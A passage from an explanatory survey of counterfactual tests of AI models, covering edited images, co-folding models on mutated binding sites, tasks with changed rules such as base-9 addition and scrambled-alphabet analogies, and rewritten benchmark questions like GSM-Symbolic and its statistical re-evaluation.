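|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 5.1% | 48.6% | 0–5% |
| o3 | 91.7% | 9.1% | 50.4% | 1–9% |
| o4-mini | 90.4% | 12.1% | 51.3% | 3–12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 26.5% | 49.8% | 0–27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.7% | 65.9% | 54.3% | 9–43% |

The separate scores show that the three OpenAI models nearly always gave the textbook answer for the illusion, whatever the picture showed. From the averages alone, all five models might have been guessing. If the overall average included only the altered illusions, it would be 13% instead of 17%.

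It is harder to tell whether the models recalled the usual number or counted badly. Their perfect scores on the originals don't show which, because a model that can't count can still recall that a Go board has 19 lines each way. All five models scored 0% on altered Go boards, but 18 or 20 thin lines are hard to count. Most of the edits also added or removed a single item, so a model that miscounts by one can give the usual number without recalling it.

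Other results in the study support recall as the explanation, at least for the animals. Moondream, a very small model trained to mark each object it counts, got 74% of the altered animals right, so the extra legs were clear enough to count. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised the five models' overall average from 17% to 38%. Telling them to answer only from what was visible raised it by just two points.

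In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) designed 554 pairs of pictures to separate the two explanations. They kept most counts small and often made larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, which puts average pair accuracy between 41% and 49.5%. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models were wrong about an edited picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Recall therefore seems to be the main problem, though bad counting contributes, since accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

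### Newer models on edited pictures

The 2025 study's finding that leading models nearly always miss the altered detail is out of date, because newer models have done much better on the same pictures. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5 averaged 31%, with 85% on chess pieces but only 5% on animals. In 2026, ByteDance's *Seed2.0* listed scores of 42.8% for GPT-5.4, 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.6% for the company's own Seed2.0 Lite.

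But newer models still have trouble with other edited pictures. In *CounterCount*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary pictures and 47.5% on edited ones. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off its reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. This may have lowered the score, although switching reasoning on in four open models raised their average by only about four points. The 2025 pictures had also been public for almost a year when ByteDance published its scores, so some models may have trained on them or similar ones. The available results don't separate these explanations from real differences in ability between models.

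The wording of the question also affects scores. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) reminded models of the usual answer before asking about the picture. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on originals and 46.7% on edited pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. Their scores on edited pictures partly measure how well they resist a misleading hint. The originals were also harder than in the other two studies, so reliance on the usual answer can't explain all the errors. Cropping or enlarging the decisive part of the picture helped these two models, but did little for several open models or made them worse.

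### Drugs placed in ruined binding sites

Biochemists have used edits of this kind to test whether models that predict how a small molecule fits into a protein have learned the physics involved. These models, called co-folding models, take the protein's amino-acid sequence and the molecule's structure and predict where the atoms go. A prediction usually counts as correct if the molecule is within about 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its position in the experimental structure.

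In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme's binding site help hold the negatively charged ATP. The researchers tried three ways of replacing the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

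| Change to the binding site | Intended effect | Probability that ATP stays bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.61 |
| All 11 replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | Removes the contacts with side chains | 0.42 |
| All 11 replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | Fills the site | 0.00 |
| Each replaced with a very different amino acid | Reverses the site's size and chemistry | 0.00 |

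All four models left ATP in place after the glycine change. After the phenylalanine change, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still put it entirely inside the site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The models might have memorised the original structure of CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data. However, three of the four also kept a drug in place in a MEK1 structure that was not in their training data.

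Masters and colleagues then made the same three changes to 285 protein complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. In its more confident predictions, the model placed the molecule in the correct position 78% of the time when the protein was unchanged. After the changes, it still placed the molecule there 42% to 52% of the time.

The simulations show which of these results to trust. After the glycine change, ATP can still bind fairly well because the protein's backbone continues to hold it and nothing blocks the site, so a model that leaves ATP in the site may be right. The other two changes give much better evidence, because ATP never stayed bound in the simulations.

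A model's answer can also change too soon. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, which should eventually stop it from binding to its enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the binding site after the first addition. The researchers describe this as the expected response, but in their simulations the glucose still had a 0.81 probability of being bound after that addition. The probability fell to 0.06 only after the second.

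Co-folding models also have no direct way to report that a molecule doesn't bind. They always place it somewhere, and only a low confidence score can indicate that the placement is doubtful. Leaving the molecule in a ruined site would be a less serious failure if the confidence score were low, but Masters and colleagues found that the share of unchanged positions hardly depended on confidence.

This may be partly because the edits leave much of the input unchanged. Most of these models look up related proteins and use them as a guide. Masters and colleagues think the lookup very likely returns the same proteins after a few amino acids change. Pfungst's first blinders had a similar weakness, since the horse could sometimes see round them. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the predicted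 shape of the protein itself stays the same when it should change.

### Faulty edits and impossible animals

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. Image generators may leave traces in the pictures they alter, and a model could respond to those traces instead of the extra leg. Such traces are unlikely to explain the low scores in the 2025 study, because the models did just as badly on game boards drawn by ordinary code. They also did no better on pictures made by a generator from their own developer.

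Traces of editing are a bigger concern for another result in the study. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal image data of one small model, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time, while the model itself was right about half the time. They concluded that the model detects the fifth leg but its prior knowledge of animals overrides this. But an image generator had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have learned to detect editing. One control would be to have the generator alter a different feature, such as an ear, and check that the classifier still labels the animal four-legged. DeGrave and colleagues used this kind of control when they swapped random patches between X-rays as well as swapping the markers. Goyal and colleagues avoided editing by finding two real photographs with different answers to the same question.

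A second objection is that edited inputs are unnatural. Dogs don't have five legs, so a model that always answers "four" will rarely be wrong about real dogs, and will often be right when one leg hides another. A low score on five-legged dogs doesn't predict many mistakes on ordinary photographs. People also rely on the usual number when they have little time. With 0.2 seconds to look, they counted the legs correctly in 93% of the original pictures and 50% of the altered ones. But a low score does suggest trouble in jobs that require noticing exceptions, such as checking products for missing parts. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual number for about 65% of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

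### Training on pairs

When a model fails on edited pairs, training it on such pairs often fixes the problem for the same kind of edit. BERT learned to handle HANS when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added similar sentences to its training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found that classifiers trained on original and rewritten reviews together did well on both.

The benefit has not reliably carried over to other data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on edited pairs for natural language inference generalised no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Joshi and He (2022) suggest that this is because people who edit sentences tend to make a few convenient changes, such as inserting "not". A model trained on those edits learns that such words matter, and may rely less on equally important words that nobody changed.

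Other methods for stopping models from using shortcuts have the same difficulty. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared 22 training methods across several datasets. The best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. Developers who train a model on one kind of edit therefore need to test it on other kinds, since a better score on the first kind may mean only that the model has learned that edit.

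## Can language models still do a task when its rules change?

While a counterfactual pair changes a detail of the input, such as the number of legs on a dog, a counterfactual task changes the rules. For example, a model that can add in base 10 now has to add in base 9. The procedure is the same but the answers differ, so a model that learned the procedure should score about as well as before, and one that learned only the usual answers should score worse.

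In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks. They treat a task as a function *f*_w that turns an input *x* into an output *y* in a world *w*, which is the set of conditions the task assumes, such as counting in base 10. An ordinary test changes only the inputs, while a counterfactual task keeps *f* and changes *w*. The researchers describe the task and the new world in the prompt, then compare the model's answer with *f*_w(*x*). The new world only has to be less common in training text than the usual one.

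### Addition in base 9

Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so addition carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 10, a person adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one ten and two, so they write 2 and carry 1 to get 62. In base 9, twelve is one nine and three, so they write 3 and carry 1 to get 63. Some sums, such as 23 + 45, can't show which rule a model followed, because they need no carrying in either base. The answer to that sum is 68 in both.

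The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got all 1,000 two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% right in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

GPT-4 might have failed because it misunderstood the instruction to use base 9. To test this, Wu and colleagues use a *comprehension check*, an easier question under the same new rule. For arithmetic, they ask which number comes next. The number after 28 is 29 in base 10, but 30 in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right in base 9. If misunderstanding the rule had been its only problem, it should have got about 90% of the sums right too.

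The check is less reassuring for the other models. An early version of Anthropic's Claude got 47.5% of the check questions right in base 9 and 0.2% of the sums. Counting in base 10 gives the right next number whenever there is nothing to carry, so Claude may often have ignored the new base altogether. That is still a failure, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude could have added in base 9.

### Programs, chess and melodies

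The table gives GPT-4's scores on eight of the tasks when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Saying what a Python program outputs | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
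| Turning compass directions into coordinates | Axes rotated by 90° | 98.0% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | One of the matching rules reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Five other word orders, averaged | 76.0% | 68.6% | 97.0% |

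Half of the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is close to guessing. The small drop for subjects and verbs could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 sentences. GPT-4 kept part of its ability on most tasks, and models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting are two ends of a continuum and that a model can do some of both.

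How far a model's score falls also depends on how many of the questions the new rule affects. In another test, GPT-4 wrote programs for a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, and the share it got right fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. But an ordinary Python program would still have worked on many of the problems. On the 53 where it would not, GPT-4's score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

### Unfamiliar rules and harder ones

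A task may also become harder when its rule changes. Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal but acknowledge that this is not always possible. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

In the melody task, an extra step could lower accuracy. Musicians often recall a note in the usual key and then move it to the new one, so the changed task contains the original task plus one more step. GPT-4 found the right note 64.3% of the time in the usual key and scored 94.3% on the comprehension check, which asks for a note from the new key's scale. If moving a note is about as easy as the check, GPT-4 should get both steps right about 0.643 × 0.943 = 61% of the time. Its actual accuracy in the new key was 44.9%, so the extra step probably explains only part of the drop. The test used only eight melodies, so this is a rough estimate.

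The results for different bases are better evidence that familiarity mattered. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which programmers use, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, which hardly anyone uses. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern, because base 16 has six more digits than base 10 and should be harder than base 11.

GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10. It was not simply recalling the answers, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for it to have seen most of their sums. But it got only 14.6% right in base 9, so it seems to have had a procedure for adding that depended on base 10.

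GPT-4 could also learn much of the new procedure quickly. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score on two-digit sums in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. They stress that this is still below the 99.9% it scored in base 10 with the same help, but the improvement also means that the first score greatly understated what GPT-4 could do.

Changing a rule can also make a test overstate a model's ability. For the logic task, the researchers rewrote true premises as false ones, for example by replacing "dogs" with "headphones". A model that had memorized the original problem could change the word back and give the memorized answer.

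Wu and colleagues did not test people, whose scores would have given some idea of how much harder the changed tasks were. In a dispute about analogies, other researchers did test people.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, a person sees *a b c d* change to *a b c e* and has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter of the first string moved one place along the alphabet. Psychologists and computer scientists have used these puzzles for decades to study how people recognise that two situations have the same structure.

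In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave these problems and three other kinds of analogy to GPT-3 and to people. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of letter-string problem. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained for these tasks. The letter-string problems used the ordinary alphabet, so the results did not show how much GPT-3 relied on it.

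Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 with a scrambled alphabet beginning *x y l k w*, which they gave in full in the prompt. They also made letters move two places instead of one. On four of the six types of problem, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right. It still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting letters into order. The answers to those two types use only letters already in the problem, while the other four require the solver to find a new letter in the alphabet.

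Hodel and West gave the same problems to 121 students, whose scores stayed high. This mattered because, according to Hodel and West, Webb had expected people to find the altered problems much harder too. Hodel and West's comprehension check was weaker because it allowed a 70% loss of accuracy. They gave GPT-3 milder versions of the changes, such as a scrambled alphabet with letters moved only one place, and took it as a good sign that GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one type of problem.

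Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell compared how well people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved analogies in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) and a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). In the longer study, they moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. They also used a better check, asking which letter came next or before. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time about the next letter and 97% about the one before, so it could follow the new order. Yet across all the alphabets, it solved only 45.2% of the simplest analogies, compared with 75.4% for people.

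On the hardest problems, which combined several changes such as reversed order and doubled letters, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%. Scores this low leave little room for a gap, so these problems are weaker evidence about whether the new alphabet caused the trouble.

### Counting, code and auxiliary demands

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-4's trouble was with counting. They argued that solving a problem in a scrambled alphabet requires converting each letter to its position, and language models were known to count badly.

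Counting would then be an *auxiliary task demand*, something a test requires besides the ability researchers want to measure. Suppose GPT-4 and a student both work out the rule in 95% of problems. If the student then always finds the right letter but GPT-4 finds it only half the time, the student scores 95% and GPT-4 47.5%, although they are equally good at analogies. Psychologists face the same problem with young children, who may fail a reasoning test because they didn't follow the instructions.

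To test the explanation, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it to use code for counting. For example, if *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, GPT-4 has to change *p d i c* in the same way. It could look up each letter's position in the scrambled alphabet, where the first change is 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10. The second string is 21 22 23 24, so it should become 21 22 23 25, or *p d i s*.

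Using code, GPT-4 did about as well as people, though people's scores were modest. Webb and colleagues' error counts imply that GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems when letters moved one place and 30 of 60 when they moved two. People scored about 51.5% on the two-place problems. Hodel and West's students had done well on problems of that kind, but their instructions included an example in the scrambled alphabet, and Webb and colleagues' instructions did not. How a model compares with people therefore depends on which people are tested and how they were prepared.

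Webb and colleagues also addressed the possibility that GPT-4 had seen Hodel and West's published problems during training. GPT-4 did equally well with code on a new scrambled alphabet. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, trained before the problems were published, did about as badly as the newer one.

But the two conditions also differed in how much GPT-4 could reason. The prompt without code told it to give only the answer, while the prompt with code left it free to reason at length, which it usually did. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from working through the problem in words. A third condition, with reasoning but no code, would have separated the two effects. One small piece of evidence suggests that code did help. In ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a string by a letter two places on. It got nine wrong, apparently because it did not use code to measure the step,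 and it did use code for this in the one it got right.

Lewis and Mitchell deny that these problems require counting. A solver only has to look at the next letter to see that *n* comes after *t* in the scrambled alphabet, and GPT-4 could do this almost perfectly in their check. They add that counting goes against the spirit of letter-string problems, which were meant to test general ways of making analogies, not arithmetic on letter positions. This is a fair objection to treating GPT-4's success with code as proof that it could reason within the new alphabet. But code that finds positions doesn't supply the rule, so GPT-4 still had to notice that the last letter had moved along the alphabet and apply the same change to another string.

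Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder to explain by counting. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had also used grids of digits in which the solver fills in the missing bottom-right entry. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine trials of a comprehension check. A different auxiliary demand may still have lowered its accuracy, because language models produce text from beginning to end and can simply continue the pattern only when the gap comes last.

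The code experiment showed that GPT-4's low scores did not prove it was unable to reason by analogy, but did not establish that trouble with counting had caused those scores.

### Five newer models on the same alphabet

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) tested five newer models on the same kinds of problem in Hodel and West's scrambled alphabet. Each model answered 600 problems with letters one place apart and 600 with letters two places apart.

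| Model | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

GPT-5.4's scores settle one part of the dispute by showing that a language model can solve nearly all of these problems, far more than the people in Webb and colleagues' experiment did. Long and colleagues don't mention the model using code and describe only different amounts of reasoning. Even at low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.33% of the problems with letters one place apart.

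GPT-5.4 scored so close to 100% that the scrambled alphabet can't have lowered its score much. The low scores are harder to interpret because the study included no tests with the ordinary alphabet. GLM-5.3 may have trouble with the scrambled alphabet, or it may be poor at letter strings in any alphabet. Both of its scores come from the scrambled alphabet, so the fall from 58.67% to 29.50% shows only that the longer step made the problems harder for it.

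Some of the errors may also be reasonable answers to a different reading of the problem. In one type of problem, the solver is shown that *b f g h i* becomes *e f g h i* and has to repair *h i r k l*. The intended answer is *h i j k l*, which restores alphabetical order. But replacing the first letter with *e* also fits the example and gives *e i r k l*. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4 with code got all 20 problems of this type wrong, but 16 of its answers followed another valid rule.

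Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. With letters two places apart, Qwen scored 3% on these problems and GLM-5.3 7%. Leaving them out raises Qwen's overall score from 63% to about 75%, but GLM-5.3's only from 29.5% to 34%. Ambiguity could therefore explain many of Qwen's errors but few of GLM-5.3's.

### General ability or practice?

GPT-5.4's success could mean that newer models are better at applying any rule they are given, but it could also come from training on similar puzzles. The scrambled alphabet and problems like these have been public since 2023, so GPT-5.4 may have trained on them or on many other puzzles with made-up alphabets. Testing it on a newly scrambled alphabet, or on problems with no published answer, would rule out remembered answers but not training on this type of puzzle.

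Someone who practises adding in base 9 can gain a real skill, but may still be lost when asked to play chess with the knights and bishops swapped. Wu and colleagues' results for bases 8 and 16 suggest that models also do better under unusual rules they have encountered before.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested two small models that had practised extensively under the usual rules. They had trained the models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They then rewrote some problems to include a false rule, such as adding and subtracting before multiplying and dividing, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal to 20 instead of 14. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. In one case they describe, the model used the usual order instead of the new one.

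This shows that a model can do well at ordinary mathematics without being reliable when a rule changes. We can't tell whether the training caused the weakness, because the researchers did not report how the models did on the rewritten problems before training. The models were also small, so the result may not apply to GPT-5.4. A stronger test of general ability would use several unrelated, unpublished rule changes and compare each altered task with its ordinary version.

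### Questions about what would have happened

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 such questions about science, history and society. Of six models, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11.

The questions have no single right answer, so these scores come from a judge model, GPT-5.4, rather than from a count of correct answers. The judge broke each response into claims and the causal links between them. Half of the score is the share of those links that the response itself supports, and the other half comes from a list of things that a good answer to that question should cover. On a sample of responses, the judge's final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores, while people's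 scores had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. The first half of the score measures whether an explanation is coherent, so a response can earn credit for a clearly stated link that is false.

Answering such questions takes a different ability from following a changed rule, and a model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. In base 9, the rule determines the answer, and a solver has to put aside the habits of base 10. The smartphone premise leaves most of the answer open, so the solver has to use knowledge of the real world to decide what else would have changed, such as how people would have used the internet, and what would have stayed the same.

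The errors that Wang and colleagues found support the same conclusion. They examined responses that scored below 60. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.8% of these strayed from the premise, the error closest to reverting to base 10. More of them, 49.3% to 70.3%, had a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its supposed effect.

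## Do scores hold when benchmark questions are rewritten?

A test for contamination can keep the rules of a task and change only the questions, whereas a counterfactual task changes the rules. If the new questions are as hard as the published ones, a model that has learned to solve school mathematics problems should do about as well on both, while one that has memorised the published questions should do worse on the new ones.

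It is hard to match a new question's difficulty to that of the original. The more the new question differs, the less a model benefits from having memorized the original, but the harder it is to rule out other reasons for a lower score.

| New version | What a model could still use from training | What else could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem in new words | The answer and the method | Less natural wording |
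| Same problem with new names and numbers | The method | Harder arithmetic |
| New problem in the same style | Practice on problems of that kind | A harder set of problems |
| Problem that nobody has solved | General knowledge and techniques | The problem may be too hard for anyone |

Rewording alone can lower scores substantially. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a reanalysis of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose how a short passage continues. Models with no known exposure to the benchmark scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. Without results from such models, a researcher could have mistaken the effect of paraphrasing for evidence of contamination.

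### New problems in the style of GSM8K

Many of these tests start from GSM8K, a public 2021 collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote a new set, GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. According to Opoku and Banahene's summary, accuracy dropped by up to 8% for some families of models and hardly at all for others.

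Some model families scored about as well on the new problems as on GSM8K, which makes the result more convincing. If the new problems had simply been harder, all models of similar ability should have scored lower. But the drop in the other families' scores doesn't show whether those models had memorised GSM8K questions or had only been trained on very similar ones.

### Fifty variants of each question

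In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the 100 originals. The researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning and relied on patterns from their training data.

New numbers can make a question harder. For example, one original question describes 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals and 9 are stacking rings, and asks how many are bouncy balls. The answer is 14. The template made from this question sets the total between 100 and 500 and the number of balls between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original.

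ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* estimates how larger numbers affect two small models, based on how often they make mistakes in addition. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three arithmetic steps right 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original, and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's whole 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template, so they show only that larger numbers could explain a drop.

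The small number of originals is another problem. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 right, which would not be surprising if its underlying accuracy on such questions were anywhere between about 80% and 93%. Its 82.1% on the variants falls within that range. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual error bars tend to be much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

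### The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the 25 models, all with downloadable weights and at most 27 billion parameters. They left out OpenAI's four proprietary models and one other model that they couldn't get to run.

The 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, and a model that finds a problem hard will tend to get many of its variants wrong. Counting every answer as independent would therefore exaggerate the evidence. Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model, a regression that gives each problem its own level of difficulty:

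log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*_q

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and *u*_q is a random effect for how easy problem *q* is. The odds ratio is e^*b*, so a value of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high for a variant as for an original. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the regression up to 2,000 times for each model, each time on a random sample of the problems.

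Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. But the change was statistically significant for only eight models. Running 20 tests is likely to produce one or two false positives, and after the researchers corrected for this, only phi-2's drop was still significant.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The original toy question scores log 62 + log 31 + log 8 + log 9, or about 5.1. A variant with 250 toys, including 60 blocks, 40 stuffed animals and 30 rings, would score about 7.3. When they added this measure to the regression, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant.

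| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (*p*-value) | Odds ratio allowing for larger numbers (*p*-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
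| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |

A drop in score can remain even when it is no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for the larger numbers in the rewritten questions moved Gemma-2b's odds ratio only from 0.42 to 0.49, so they explain little of its drop. Measured in log odds, they explain about half of Phi-3.5-mini's drop.

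The 12 score changes that were not significant are weak evidence that nothing changed, because with only 100 originals the test can easily miss a drop of several points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 77.0% to 69.9% with a *p*-value of 0.078. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse, but they all answered the same 100 originals. If those were a little easier than their variants, every model would tend to drop, even without contamination.

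Długosz and colleagues also looked for the causes of the eight significant drops by changing the worked examples in the prompt. When the examples were short Python programs, phi-2 wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic. It then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its trouble seems to have been mainly with arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training. The re-evaluation does not establish how much contamination there was, but it undermines the inference that a model whose score drops generally lacks reasoning.

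Stronger models lose little accuracy when the names and numbers in a question change. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a sample of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and their originals. The model scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants. It got only the original right in 18 pairs and only the variant right in five.

### Clauses that should make no difference

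The most widely repeated result from GSM-Symbolic came from a different change, which the re-evaluation did not cover. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but should not affect the answer, such as one saying that some of the fruit was smaller than average. Scores dropped by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses for the new test. The three models' scores dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically significant.

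Some of the rejected clauses were faulty. According to one, a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two, which would change the total. In such cases the model may have been right and the answer key wrong. Since GPT-4o also did well on the 117 clean questions, ambiguous clauses may have caused part of its drop in 2024.

But the filter may also have removed fair questions. Another rejected clause mentioned that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each last season, which most readers would ignore in a question about this season. A language model, GPT-5.5, chose which clauses to keep, so the filter may have removed the ones that mislead language models. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses. Claude Opus kept 36%, and the drops in score were still not significant with its choices. The result would have been more convincing if people had judged the clauses.

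*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tries to separate the effect of a misleading clause from the effect of a longer question. It compares each misleading clause with a filler clause that contains the same number but has no bearing on the calculation. When models reasoned step by step, the filler lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, about half as much as the misleading clause. Filler without numbers had no detectable effect, so length alone did not explain the errors. The extra number caused some of them, and its apparent relevance caused further errors.

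In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic and, when scoring the altered questions, gave more weight to larger changes in the text.

| Model | Original questions | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
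| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

Of these four models, only GPT-4o-mini had serious trouble. But a model could also pass this test by ignoring every added sentence, including those that matter. Golsefid checked for this by making some questions impossible to answer. When a question rested on an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini pointed this out 47% of the time, while the other three models did so only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer.

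Distraction also remains a problem for some models that reason at length. In *DAGGER* (2026), which uses mathematics problems in Bangla, irrelevant information lowered reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points. The best of them, Qwen 3-8B, is small, so the result may not hold for leading models.

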